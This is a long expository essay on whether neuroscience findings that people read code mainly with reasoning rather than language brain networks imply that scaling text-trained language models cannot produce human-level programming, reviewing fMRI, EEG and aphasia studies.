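# Skills beyond language, the brain systems behind them, and what text-trained models can learn

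## The argument and its premises

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word or word piece at a time. The text can be English or source code, and Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training, already produced both. People process the two differently. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, found that people reading code rely mainly on brain areas for general problem solving. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, found that expert programmers read code with brain areas distinct from those for language.

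Some writers reason that if programming is not a language skill in the brain, a machine that has learned only language has not learned to program, and a bigger machine of the same kind will not learn it either. The same reasoning would apply to mathematics, planning and much practical work. Programming is the best case for examining this argument because the skill lies outside the brain's language areas but its products are text, so developers can train and test a language model on it without cameras or robots.

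### Brain networks, scanners and localizers

A brain network is a set of separate patches of tissue that respond to the same kinds of task and whose activity rises and falls together. Evelina Fedorenko, an MIT neuroscientist whose group has scanned about 1,400 people, described the language network in Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025). It consists of three areas in the left frontal lobe and a couple more along the temporal lobe. She says it stores the mappings between words and meanings and the rules for combining words. She calls it "a pretty shallow system" that works on at most eight to ten words at a time and responds as strongly to grammatical nonsense, such as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", as to sentences that make sense.

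The multiple demand network lies in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain and is named for the variety of hard tasks that engage it. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023), a review by linguists and neuroscientists including Fedorenko, lists logic, mathematics, reasoning about physical objects and reading code. The network handles these tasks even when the problem is presented in words, as problems are to a language model.

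Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood, not the firing of neurons. When a brain area becomes active, its supply of oxygenated blood grows by more than the area uses, according to *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*, and the signal rises. Experiments on people showed this rise, contrary to an early guess that the signal would fall because active neurons consume oxygen. The signal rises a few seconds after the activity, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. This delay makes fMRI too slow to follow the separate steps of reading a line of code.

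Researchers disagree about how reliably the blood signal measured by fMRI tracks brain activity. The Technical University of Munich's *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator* (2025) reported that a raised signal goes with reduced brain activity in around 40% of cases. But the oxygen estimates behind that figure are noisy, and where they are clear enough to show the direction of change, metabolism nearly always rises when the signal does. A more important limit for the argument about machines is that fMRI shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them.

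The networks' locations vary slightly from person to person, so researchers begin with a localizer, a short separate task that finds a network in each person. For the language network, the person reads sentences and then a control without meaning or grammar, such as strings of made-up words. The spots where the two responses differ greatly are that person's language network. For the multiple demand network, researchers compare responses to hard and easy versions of a task. Then the person reads code, and the researchers measure the response in those spots. Anatomical labels are a poor substitute for a localizer. Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that Broca's area, long associated with language, plans mouth movements and is just as active when a person speaks nonsense words.

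### Next-token prediction and scaling

Developers train a language model on a large body of existing text, which software first cuts into words and word pieces called tokens. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really comes next becomes more probable. Over a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the procedure reduces the average penalty

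$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty at a position is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The formula is the same for English and Python, and anything that makes the next token easier to predict lowers the penalty, whether it is a rule of grammar, a fact or the result of a calculation. According to Mahowald and colleagues, a model can learn something this way only if the information is in the text and word prediction can extract it.

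Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training text and computation while keeping the method much the same. The argument from the brain is an objection to this strategy.

### The argument in four premises

The Atlantic's *The Difference Between Speaking and Thinking* (2023) gave an early statement of the argument within weeks of the first version of the review by Mahowald and colleagues. It reported on the review and went a step further, arguing that if the language network is not responsible for mathematics, music or programming, there is "no reason" to expect a network trained on terabytes of text to be good at them, and that better word prediction would bring general intelligence little closer. Benjamin Riley applied similar reasoning to the AI investment boom in *Large language mistake*, a November 2025 essay in The Verge. He wrote that language models emulate the communicative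 function of language, not thinking, "no matter how many data centers we build". According to Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, his evidence includes fMRI and the observation that people who lose language do not lose the ability to think as a result.

Both writers phrase the inference as a lack of reason to expect success, which is weaker than a reason to expect failure. To get the latter, for programming, takes four premises:

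1. People program with brain systems other than those for language and vision.
2. A language model supplies only what the language network supplies.
3. Human-level programming requires what those other systems do.
4. Training on more text will not produce it.

If the premises are true, scaling text-trained models (those trained only on text, including code) will not bring them to human-level programming. The first premise includes vision because people have to see code to read it, but no one thinks that seeing it is the hard part.

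The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 and does not need premise 1. The brain finding is meant to support premise 3: people use these systems to program, so programming must need what the systems do. This is an inference from how humans program to how anything must program, and it needs its own defence.

Premise 2 has some support from neuroscientists. Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that the language network is very similar in many ways to "early LLMs". In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues found that a model's ability to predict activity in the language network grows more in step with its grasp of linguistic rules than with its ability to use language. But premise 2 depends on the word "only", and showing that two systems are alike doesn't show everything that either can do.

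### Three ways to lack a system

A person who says that a language model lacks the multiple demand network may mean any of three things.

The model may lack the brain tissue that supports a skill, but this is true of every computer program and has no bearing on scaling. A language model has no left temporal lobe, yet it produces grammatical English, so missing tissue does not by itself rule out a skill.

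The model may instead lack the function, meaning that no part of it does the job that the brain network does in people, such as tracking a variable's value through each pass of a loop. Researchers can test this claim on a given model by measuring its performance and by switching off parts of it to see which abilities suffer. The claim matters for scaling because, if a task needs the missing function, its absence would explain why the model fails and identify what a larger model would have to gain.

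Another possible explanation is that the model cannot learn the function from text, however large it is made. This is a claim about text and a training method, so one model's failures cannot establish it. Only this explanation implies that the weakness will last.

Premise 2 requires that models lack a function, and premise 4 requires that they cannot acquire it. Both claims are open to doubt, whereas models certainly lack brain tissue. The argument therefore looks stronger than it is when a writer switches between these three meanings of "missing" without saying so. Brain scans cannot settle either premise, because scanning a person doesn't measure what happens inside a model or what it can learn from text.

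### What Mahowald and colleagues claimed

The review that set off much of this discussion, by Mahowald and colleagues, first appeared in January 2023, and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a revised version in March 2024 (McGovern Institute, *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning*, 2024). It divides mastery of a language into formal and functional competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. For example, English speakers say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where the verb agrees with "dogs" even though "bedroom" is closer to it, and they accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but reject "a days". Functional linguistic competence is the use of language to do things in the world, which draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning and the ability to track a changing situation.

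They support the division with evidence from brain disorders. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still play chess, compose music and solve arithmetic problems and logic puzzles. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

Mahowald and colleagues use this division to identify two fallacies. The first is assuming that anything good at language must also be good at thought. People make this mistake with chatbots because, until recently, every fluent speaker they met was another person. The second is assuming that a model that is bad at thought must also be a bad model of language, so that its mistakes in arithmetic or common sense make it worthless to linguistics. They cite the models' record on grammar against this second fallacy. One model,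 trained on about as much text as a child might encounter, scored 86% on a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, compared with 89% for people.

The reported functional weaknesses are those of models from 2020 to 2023. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not reliably three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still failed at arithmetic with large numbers. GPT-3 accepted that a dax can fly after being told that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin. Models continued "Arthur doesn't own a dog" with "The dog is brown". One research group had reported that models could infer a character's false belief about an object that someone had moved. Scores fell below chance when other researchers added simple controls, such as telling the character about the move.

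One item on the list changed between the two versions of the review. In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues wrote that models were by design unable to track information over long texts, since their input held 512 to 2,048 tokens. In 2024, they wrote that developers were tackling the problem with longer inputs, which suggests that the limit was adjustable.

Mahowald and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone "appears insufficient" for functional competence. They speculated that successful models would need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, as the brain has, but granted that a system without such divisions could in theory behave the same way. Developers might build in the separation by joining a language model to a calculator, a memory store or a logical inference program. It might also emerge in training if the design lets parts of a single network specialise. *Are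 formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether it has emerged in existing models.

This is much weaker than the four premises. The 2024 version expressly denies that functional competence is out of reach for language-based models. It allows that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of it, because text contains so much information about the world. This comes close to rejecting premise 4. The 2023 version limits its claims to "pure" models such as the original GPT-3. ChatGPT had been trained further on human feedback, and the review counts it as more than a language model in this sense.

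The division has critics from opposite sides. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told The Atlantic that models are not so good at language to begin with. A chatbot asked for "the second blue ball" in a row of green, blue and blue balls might pick the second ball in the row, which is the first blue one. Anna Ivanova, one of the review's two lead authors, replied that the example tests language use, because the listener has to picture the scene. Her reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily researchers can reclassify a failure from one side of the division to the other.

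Other critics doubt that language and thought are so separate in people. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in the brain do not show that language and thought develop separately in a person. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and her colleagues go too far in excluding language from thought, since people thinking about democracy may rehearse conversations about it. If language helps to build or carry out reasoning, a model that learns from language may learn more than grammar. These objections therefore weaken the four-premise argument too, whatever the critics think of language models.

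### What counts as human-level skill

Testing premises 3 and 4 requires a definition of "human-level" that specifies both the task and the group of people used for comparison. The brain studies concern reading code, whereas claims about machines usually concern writing software. A model may match people at one task, such as predicting the output of a ten-line function, but fail at another, such as repairing a fault in a large unfamiliar program or designing a new system. The group matters because matching a professional with ten years' practice is much harder than matching a student after one term of Python.

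Reliability is harder to establish, because one striking success or absurd failure proves little. Mahowald and colleagues ask for many test items in varied wording, and they warn that the items, or near copies, may have appeared in a model's training text. A fair test therefore uses new problems and reports how often the model succeeds and how many attempts it was allowed.

Tool use also affects what a test measures. If a model passes an arithmetic test by calling a calculator, the combined system can do arithmetic, but the result doesn't show that the model learned arithmetic from text. Programmers run their code and look things up, so a comparison that lets only the people do this measures access to tools as much as skill.

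A workable definition, then, is that a model has human-level skill at a stated task if it succeeds at least as often as a stated group of people on new problems, using the same tools and materials. A model specially trained on the task can still qualify, since programmers train too, but the training affects what its success shows. If all of that training used text, success is evidence against a limit on text-trained models, but much weaker evidence about what next-token prediction can achieve alone.

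## Which brain systems people use to read code

The first premise of the argument is that people program with brain systems other than those for language and vision. Early imaging studies of programmers left this open. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that Siegmund and colleagues scanned people reading code in 2014 and 2017 and found activity on the left side of the brain, in regions associated with working memory, attention and language, which include both candidate networks.

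One weakness of the early studies was their choice of comparison task. An fMRI result is a difference between two tasks, so it depends as much on the comparison task as on the task of interest. Floyd and colleagues (2017), for example, compared reading code with reading prose. *Contribution of the language network to the comprehension of Python programming code* points out that such a comparison may subtract any language activity that code produces.

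The other weakness was inferring an area's function from its location. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (Karas, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that activity in Broca's area increases as programmers read more complex code. If Broca's area plans mouth movements, as Fedorenko says, this is poor evidence that reading code uses the language network. The two 2020 studies used localizers, and one also used a much tighter comparison.

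### Reading the code and working out the answer

To predict what a program will output, a person has to understand the notation and then work out the result. If the program adds up the first three numbers in a list, the reader has to understand which name refers to the list, what the loop does and which variable holds the result. Then the reader has to do the sum, which would be the same if the problem were written in English.

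Ivanova and colleagues therefore wrote every problem in two versions, one in code and one in ordinary sentences, and showed each volunteer only one version of any problem. Both versions require the same operations, so subtracting the brain's response to the sentences from its response to the code removes the part due to solving the problem and leaves the part that reading code adds.

In the first experiment, 24 adults were given 72 problems, some written in the programming language Python and some in sentences. Half involved arithmetic and half manipulating strings of text. A third of the programs ran straight through, a third contained a "for" loop, which repeats a step, and a third contained an "if" statement, which runs a step only when a condition holds. The volunteers chose the output from four options and got 85% of the code problems right. In the second experiment, 19 adults read programs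 in ScratchJr, a language for children aged five to seven in which graphical blocks make a cartoon character move. They then judged whether a short video matched the program.

The localizer for the multiple demand network used no code or words. Volunteers memorised the positions of eight squares on a grid in the hard condition and four in the easy one. The made-up words from the language localizer also served as a low baseline for the main task. The table gives the differences in response that Ivanova and colleagues estimated. Their absolute sizes are hard to interpret, but they can be compared with one another.

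| Comparison | Multiple demand, Python | Multiple demand, ScratchJr | Language, Python | Language, ScratchJr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code minus sentence problems | +1.03 | +1.38 | −0.98 | −0.99 |
| Code minus made-up words | +2.17 | +1.23 | +0.78 | +0.15 (not significant) |

The multiple demand network responded more strongly to code than to the same problem in English, even though people generally took longer on the English version. For Python, the two rows also let us roughly split the response into two parts. Code exceeded made-up words by 2.17, of which 1.03 came from reading the code and 1.14, about half, came from working on the problem, which isn't specific to code.

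The language network gave a weaker and less consistent response. It responded less to code than to sentences, as one would expect. In the more informative comparison, with made-up words, Python produced a reliable response but ScratchJr did not.

Ivanova and colleagues think the language network was more likely responding to the content of the Python problems than to the English words in the code. When they replaced the English variable names in half of the problems with Japanese ones, the network's response did not detectably change in the 18 volunteers who knew no Japanese. The fine-grained pattern of activity during code problems also resembled the pattern during sentence problems slightly more than it resembled the pattern during ordinary reading (correlations of 0.69 and 0.65).

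The researchers concluded that people can understand code without engaging the language network, but this conclusion relies on results from ScratchJr, a graphical language. Python is more relevant to an argument about machines that learn from text, and it produced a weak response in the language network.

Ivanova and colleagues also looked for an area specific to code and found none. Of the 20 regions in the multiple demand network, 17 responded more to Python than to the matching sentences. Three regions in the left frontal lobe responded more to Python than to the hard memory task, but the difference between their responses to code and to sentences was no larger than in the rest of the network. A search of the whole brain found only visual areas, which reacted to ScratchJr's colourful icons.

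The researchers infer from this that the multiple demand network also stores what people know about a programming language, such as its syntax for lists. This inference is bold because it rests on their failure to find a specialised area elsewhere. They acknowledge that such an area might develop only after years of practice, or might be too small for fMRI to detect.

### Overlap with logic, and the question of sides

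Liu, Kim and colleagues, whose study appeared alongside Ivanova's, scanned 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience, including nearly six in Python. On each trial with real code, a volunteer studied a five-line function for 24 seconds, saw an input and judged whether a proposed output was correct. In the comparison task, the volunteer memorised a function with the words and symbols shuffled within each line. Real code produced more activity than shuffled code in the frontal and parietal lobes, mainly on the left, and in part of the left temporal lobe. The volunteers were slower on the shuffled code, so difficulty doesn't explain the extra activity.

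The same people also did four other tasks:

- Logic: deciding whether two statements such as "If either not Z or not Y then X" are consistent.
- Mathematics: deciding whether X has the same value in two equations.
- Language: deciding whether an active and a passive sentence mean the same thing.
- Executive control: picking out the odd digit among three and pressing the matching button, even when the digit's position suggests a different button. Researchers commonly use this task to locate the multiple demand network.

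Liu, Kim and colleagues then measured how closely each task's map of brain activity resembled the map for code. The map for logic was the most similar. The maps for mathematics, language and the digit task were less similar to the code map, and there was no detectable difference in how closely those three resembled it. Only half of the volunteers showed more overlap between code and language than expected by chance.

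Code overlapped no more with the digit task, a standard localizer for the general-purpose network, than with language. This complicates the usual summary of these findings, because the overlap with the digit task should be strong if people read code with that network. Liu, Kim and colleagues suggest that code, logic and mathematics share a part of the executive system that reaches further forward in the frontal lobe than the areas used for simple rule-following tasks. Ivanova and colleagues, using a different localizer, found that most of the general-purpose network responded to code.

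Whether reading code relies on general executive control or formal logic hardly matters for premise 1, because neither would make it a language task. The difference matters more for premise 3, because it affects which abilities a machine would need. General executive control means holding information in mind and directing attention, while formal logic means manipulating variables according to rules, which is closer to what a program does.

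Ivanova and colleagues also reported activity on both sides of the brain, whereas Liu, Kim and colleagues reported it mainly on the left. The different comparison tasks can account for this apparent disagreement. Memorising shuffled code involves neither understanding a program nor working out its result, so comparing it with real code captures the activity from both. Comparing code with matched sentences captures only the activity from reading code.

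Ivanova's data support this account. Python produced a stronger response on the left when compared with made-up words, but no difference between the sides when compared with sentence problems. This suggests that working on the problem favours the left and reading the notation uses both sides. Liu, Kim and colleagues say that subtracting the response to sentences might instead remove left-sided language activity and so hide a left-sided response to code. They also warn that 15 people are too few to support strong conclusions about such differences.

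The researchers did find a link between code and language. The more strongly a person's language activity favoured the left side of the brain, the more their code activity did too, and the language measure accounted for about 66% of the variation in the code measure. They suggest that programming may come to rely on the part of the executive system best connected to the language network. The brain area that recognises written words also tends to be on the same side as a person's language network.

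### Information about code in the language areas

A brain area can respond weakly on average, but its detailed pattern of activity can still contain information about a task. To look for this information, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns into groups, on activity from one part of a scan and test it on another. If the classifier sorts "for" loops and "if" statements correctly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, the area's activity differs between the two.

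In 2020, Liu, Kim and colleagues found that a classifier could do this with 64.7% accuracy in the frontal areas that responded to code and 67.4% in the parietal ones. They did not test language areas located separately in each person. Liu and Bedny (2022) tested these areas using the same scans in *Language system contributes to 'gist' extraction during code comprehension*, and accuracy in the temporal language areas was 72.3%. The fuller analysis, in *Contribution of the language network to the comprehension of Python programming code*, found no part of the cortex with higher accuracy.

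The classifier might have detected only the words "for" and "if". To guard against this, the researchers included some conditional functions without the word "if", as well as shuffled functions that kept the words of the real ones but lost their structure. The classifier failed on the shuffled functions, which suggests that the pattern reflects the code's structure. However, each volunteer saw only 24 shuffled functions, compared with 96 real ones, so the classifier had less shuffled code to learn from.

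In a follow-up that MIT says involved many of the researchers from Ivanova's study, Srikant and colleagues (2022) also used activity in the language network to distinguish types of program. Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Language as "assistive technology" for programming*, scanned 30 students who had completed a one-semester Python course. In two areas associated with high-level language processing, a classifier trained on brain activity for Python could distinguish loops from conditionals in plain-English descriptions, and one trained on the English descriptions could do the same for Python.

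Liu and Bedny propose that the language network extracts the gist of a program and passes it to the reasoning network, which works out the algorithm. The timing in the 2022 analysis is consistent with this. The signal in the language areas peaked about 5 seconds after the code appeared, and the signal in the reasoning network peaked about 15 seconds after. But an earlier peak does not show that the language network passes information to the reasoning network, and the brain may not use a pattern that a classifier can detect. Brain damage provides more direct evidence about whether the brain uses it.

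These results count against a strict reading of premise 1. Most of the brain activity during code reading is outside the language network, but the language network's activity varies with what the code does. The four-premise argument can still hold if "mainly" is added to premise 1, but that change makes it harder to infer that a system that did only what the language network does would not understand code at all.

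### What students bring to a first programming course

Programming is too recent for the brain to have evolved for it. According to the neural recycling hypothesis, people acquire such cultural skills by putting existing brain representations to a new use. If this is true of programming, people's brains already represent repetition and conditions before they learn Python, and a course teaches them a new notation for these concepts. Alternatively, the representations might form from scratch as people learn to program.

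Yun-Fei Liu and Marina Bedny compared these possibilities in *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms* (2025). They scanned 22 college students before and after their first programming course, which lasted a semester. At the first scan, the students could not read Python, so they read pseudocode, plain-English descriptions of what Python functions do. If the representations formed from scratch during the course, activity in the reasoning network should not have distinguished loops from conditionals then.

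After the course, reading Python activated a left-sided frontal and parietal reasoning network, which the researchers had located with a separate task. The same network had already responded to the pseudocode before the course, and its patterns of activity differed between "for" and "if" at both scans. The patterns before and after the course also shared information, as the recycling hypothesis predicts. The result also adds to the case for premise 1, because plain English about an algorithm engaged the reasoning network.

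Some of the public claims about the study go further than its data. *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (Rosen, 2025), a Johns Hopkins news article, says that the same groups of neurons responded before and after the course. But each point in an fMRI scan covers many neurons, so the scans cannot show whether the same cells responded both times. Bedny told Rosen that people "might even be born with" the capacity to code. College students have had about two decades to learn about repetition and conditions from recipes, rules and conditional promises, so the scans cannot distinguish an inborn ability from one acquired in childhood.

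Liu and Bedny mention artificial neural networks as systems in which such representations form from scratch, which limits what the recycling result implies for language models. The result helps explain how a person can learn basic Python in one semester, since they already have much of what they need. A learner starting without the logic would have to learn it along with the notation. That may take far more examples, but the result doesn't show that the learner would fail.

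### Language aptitude and the speed of learning

The scans of experienced readers of code leave open whether language helps people learn programming. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) studied this in 36 adults who had never programmed. Before the volunteers took ten 45-minute online lessons in Python, the researchers tested their reasoning, memory, number skills and aptitude for learning foreign languages. They also recorded the volunteers' resting brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

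The researchers then measured how fast each person progressed through the lessons, how well they could program a game of rock-paper-scissors, and how they scored on a multiple-choice test about Python. For each outcome they used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction. The table shows what percentage of the variation between people each predictor accounted for. A dash means the predictor was not in the final model.

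| Outcome | Language aptitude | Fluid reasoning | Working memory | Resting EEG | Number skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | 43.1 | 12.8 | – | 10.0 | 6.1 | 72 |
| Quality of the program | 8.7 | 50.1 | 7.8 | – | – | 66.7 |
| Multiple-choice test | – | 30.9 | – | 20.3 | – | 51.2 |

Averaged over the three outcomes, fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and working memory accounted for 34%, language aptitude for 17%, resting EEG for 10% and number skills for 2%.

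The 43.1% figure for language aptitude and speed of learning may overstate language aptitude's share. The predictors overlap, and a stepwise model assigns whatever the first predictor shares with the others to the first. Taken alone, fluid reasoning correlated more strongly with speed of learning than language aptitude did (0.66 and 0.56). Based on the simple correlations, language aptitude's share is closer to 30% for both speed of learning and program quality.

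According to Prat and colleagues, aptitude for learning a second language consists partly of general abilities such as fluid intelligence and working memory, so a language aptitude test does not measure the language network alone. Their finding that people who learn languages easily also tend to learn Python easily is compatible with the scans, because some of the abilities used for both may lie outside the language network. Ivanova and colleagues allow that the language network may help people learn to program even if skilled readers of code do not need it.

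Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations*, tested whether experienced programmers react to faulty code the way readers react to faulty sentences. They analysed EEG recordings from 45 people reading lines of Python piece by piece. Invalid syntax produced a brain response that also follows grammatical errors in ordinary language, and the response was stronger in people who knew more Python. Code with an implausible meaning produced the response seen when a word doesn't fit its sentence, and this did not depend on the reader's skill.

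The resemblance does not establish that the same brain areas are involved. EEG is poor at locating activity, and Kuo and Prat note that music and mathematics can produce these responses too. They suggest that the responses reflect a common way of fitting successive items into a larger structure. If so, two networks in different locations may perform similar computations on different material, a possibility that Ivanova and colleagues also accept.

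### Writing code and professional skill

Most of this evidence concerns people reading a few lines of code, whereas premise 1 is about programming. Writing code is harder to study in a scanner, where people must lie still and ordinary keyboards cause interference. Krueger and colleagues (2020) used a keyboard made largely of plastic, with its electronics outside the scanning room. According to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, they found that writing code engages areas on both sides of the brain associated with attention, working memory and planning. They compared writing code with writing prose, so the result shows what code requires beyond prose and excludes any language activity common to both.

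In 2026, Karas, Chang and colleagues reanalysed scans of 23 of those students. The students had a minute each to write short pieces of C++, such as a function that checks whether a number is positive, and prose answers to questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many. For each moment of the scan, the researchers gave a language model the question and the text typed so far, then used the model's internal activity to predict the signal at each point in the student's brain.

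The predictions were more accurate for code than for prose, and most accurate in the right frontal pole, at the front of the brain and far from the left-sided language network. This gives premise 1 some support, but the two tasks differ in more than the kind of text. A function that tests for a positive number can take only a few forms, while an opinion about friendship can take many, so the model may simply have tracked the more constrained answers better. The best-predicted locations also varied widely between students. Karas, Chang and colleagues associate the frontal pole with delayed intentions and with combining information, but this again infers function from location.

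There is less evidence about debugging. *Contribution of the language network to the comprehension of Python programming code* cites a 2018 study by Castelhano and colleagues in which looking for errors that stop a program from working as intended produced more activity in frontal and parietal reasoning areas than reading a correct program.

The effect of expertise is unclear. Ivanova and colleagues found no significant relation between proficiency and the response of either network, though they caution that their groups were small. In the study by Liu, Kim and colleagues, neither years of experience nor test scores predicted how much brain responses to code and language overlapped. But Kuo and Prat report that Floyd and colleagues found responses to code and to English more alike in experts than in novices. If that finding is right, responses to code may become more like responses to language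 with practice, and studies of students would miss the change.

Karas, Gold and colleagues (2025) note in *Studying Programmers Without Programming* that brain scans of people doing coding tasks have not shown consistent differences by experience. They used scans of programmers at rest instead. EEG has not settled whether such differences exist either, and *Neural Signatures of Programming Expertise* (2026) criticises earlier EEG studies of expertise for small samples and highly simplified tasks.

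Reading large programs may use additional brain systems. Ivanova and colleagues note that following a story engages brain areas beyond those that process single sentences, and they expect something similar could happen with code. A professional programmer fixing a bug in an unfamiliar codebase has to decide which files to read, remember what other people's functions do and guess what those people intended. The snippets in these experiments, such as a five-line function that alters a string, require almost none of this.

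## Whether the task requires the systems that people use

Premise 3 is that human-level programming requires what the brain systems outside the language network do. Drawing this conclusion from brain scans takes two inferences, either of which can fail. The first is that because these systems are active when people program, people need them to program. The second is that because people need them, anything that programs needs what these systems do.

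### Activity and necessity

An area can be active during a task that people could do without it. It might respond to effort or duplicate work that another area does. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) gives language as an example. Scans often show language activity on both sides of the brain, but language problems in patients with brain damage mostly follow damage to the left side, so scans alone would overstate the role of the right.

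Programming requires some way to take in code, but it doesn't require sight. Sighted people use visual areas of the brain to read code, while blind programmers listen to it through screen-reader software or feel it on a braille display. These visual areas may still be active in blind programmers, because in people blind from birth they often respond to touch, sound and language.

Brain damage gives more direct evidence. If a person loses an area but keeps a skill, the skill does not depend on that area, at least in that person after recovery. The evidence is stronger when damage elsewhere has the opposite effect, impairing the skill but sparing language. This pair of results, called a double dissociation, rules out the explanation that any damage impairs one task first because it is harder.

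### Calculating and reasoning without grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. None could reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". The researchers gave them arithmetic in which order and structure also matter, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, or sums with brackets. The men could use pencil and paper but not a calculator.

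| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction in both orders (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in both orders (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Multiplication (of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |

The bracket scores look weaker than the others, but few of the errors came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. S.A. made four such errors, P.R. two and S.O. one. The men could also generate endless series, such as ever larger numbers that stay below 2, although none could build new clauses in speech or writing.

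The multiplication scores show that brain activity can be a misleading guide to which areas a task requires. In healthy people, multiplication activates the angular gyrus, an area towards the back of the left hemisphere that some researchers think retrieves memorised tables in verbal form. S.A. and P.R. multiplied well despite extensive damage there. S.O. had the most difficulty, even though his angular gyrus was intact and he had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training.

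All three men still understood many single words, so the study is better evidence that people can calculate without grammar than that they can calculate without vocabulary. But S.A. and S.O. could calculate with two- and three-digit numbers even though they were unreliable with number words, so they probably weren't calculating in words.

Arithmetic is only a small part of programming. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, used a task closer to programming. Volunteers saw lists of numbers turn into other lists, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule from a series of examples. A rule might add 2 to every number, remove repeated numbers or rotate the list by three places. Each rule can be written as a short computer program, so the task amounts to working out what an unseen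 program does from its inputs and outputs.

Two men with profound aphasia attempted the task. S.A., who had taken part in the 2005 study and was now 78, found 19 of 25 rules, and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither man's performance differed significantly from that of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. On a standard test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, the two men scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages.

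Kean and colleagues also scanned 29 healthy adults, at least 17 of whom did each reasoning task. They compared a demanding version of each task with an easier one, so that the difference in brain activity would reflect reasoning rather than reading or looking. For example, one set of syllogisms used the rule that a large block is never yellow. In the easier version, volunteers learned that the block was large and judged whether it was therefore not yellow. In the harder version, they learned that it was yellow and judged whether it was therefore not large.

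| Comparison | Extra response in the language network | Did the multiple demand network respond more? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences minus made-up words | 1.55 | – |
| Finding a rule minus applying it | 0.26 | Yes |
| Hard minus easy syllogisms | −0.04 (not significant) | No |
| Hard minus easy shape puzzles | 0.15 (not significant) | Yes |

People have to read the syllogisms, so the language network responded to them about as strongly as to ordinary sentences. But it did not respond more when the deduction was harder. Finding a rule produced a small but reliable response in the network, so the abstract's statement that logical reasoning does not engage it is a little too strong.

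The multiple demand network did not respond to harder deduction either. A whole-brain search found other frontal and parietal areas that did. This fits the earlier finding by Liu, Kim and colleagues that brain activity for code overlaps more with activity for logic than with activity for a standard executive task. Premise 3 therefore covers several systems, and a machine might have the counterpart of one without the others.

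These results have limits. The patients did not attempt the syllogisms, which are verbal, so the evidence that pure deduction survives the loss of language comes from scans alone. There were also only two patients, although Kean and colleagues point out that such severe aphasia is rare and that people with milder aphasia might reason with what remains of their language network. All the patients in both studies learned to reason and calculate before they lost language, so neither study shows whether a child needs language to acquire these abilities.

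Larger studies of patients sometimes find that language and calculation are impaired together. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, linked trouble with exact numbers to damage in left frontal and temporal areas associated with language. The link disappeared when they accounted for the severity of each person's aphasia, so the two impairments were closely related.

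Kean and colleagues reply to studies of this kind that one stroke can damage two neighbouring networks, so a patient can lose both skills even if neither depends on the other. A few people who calculate well without grammar are therefore stronger evidence than a large group who have lost both. These few may have unusual brains, or brains that reorganised after the injury, but they still show that a human brain can calculate without working grammar.

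### Damage outside the language network

The other half of the double dissociation concerns fluid intelligence, also called fluid reasoning. In the study by Prat and colleagues, it was the best predictor of how well beginners wrote a program.

In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with long-standing brain damage. A localizer can't find a network in tissue that is gone, so they used scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each patient's damage fell within each network. They estimated how much ability each person had lost by comparing scores on shape and letter puzzles with the scores expected from age and a reading test that indicates intelligence before the injury.

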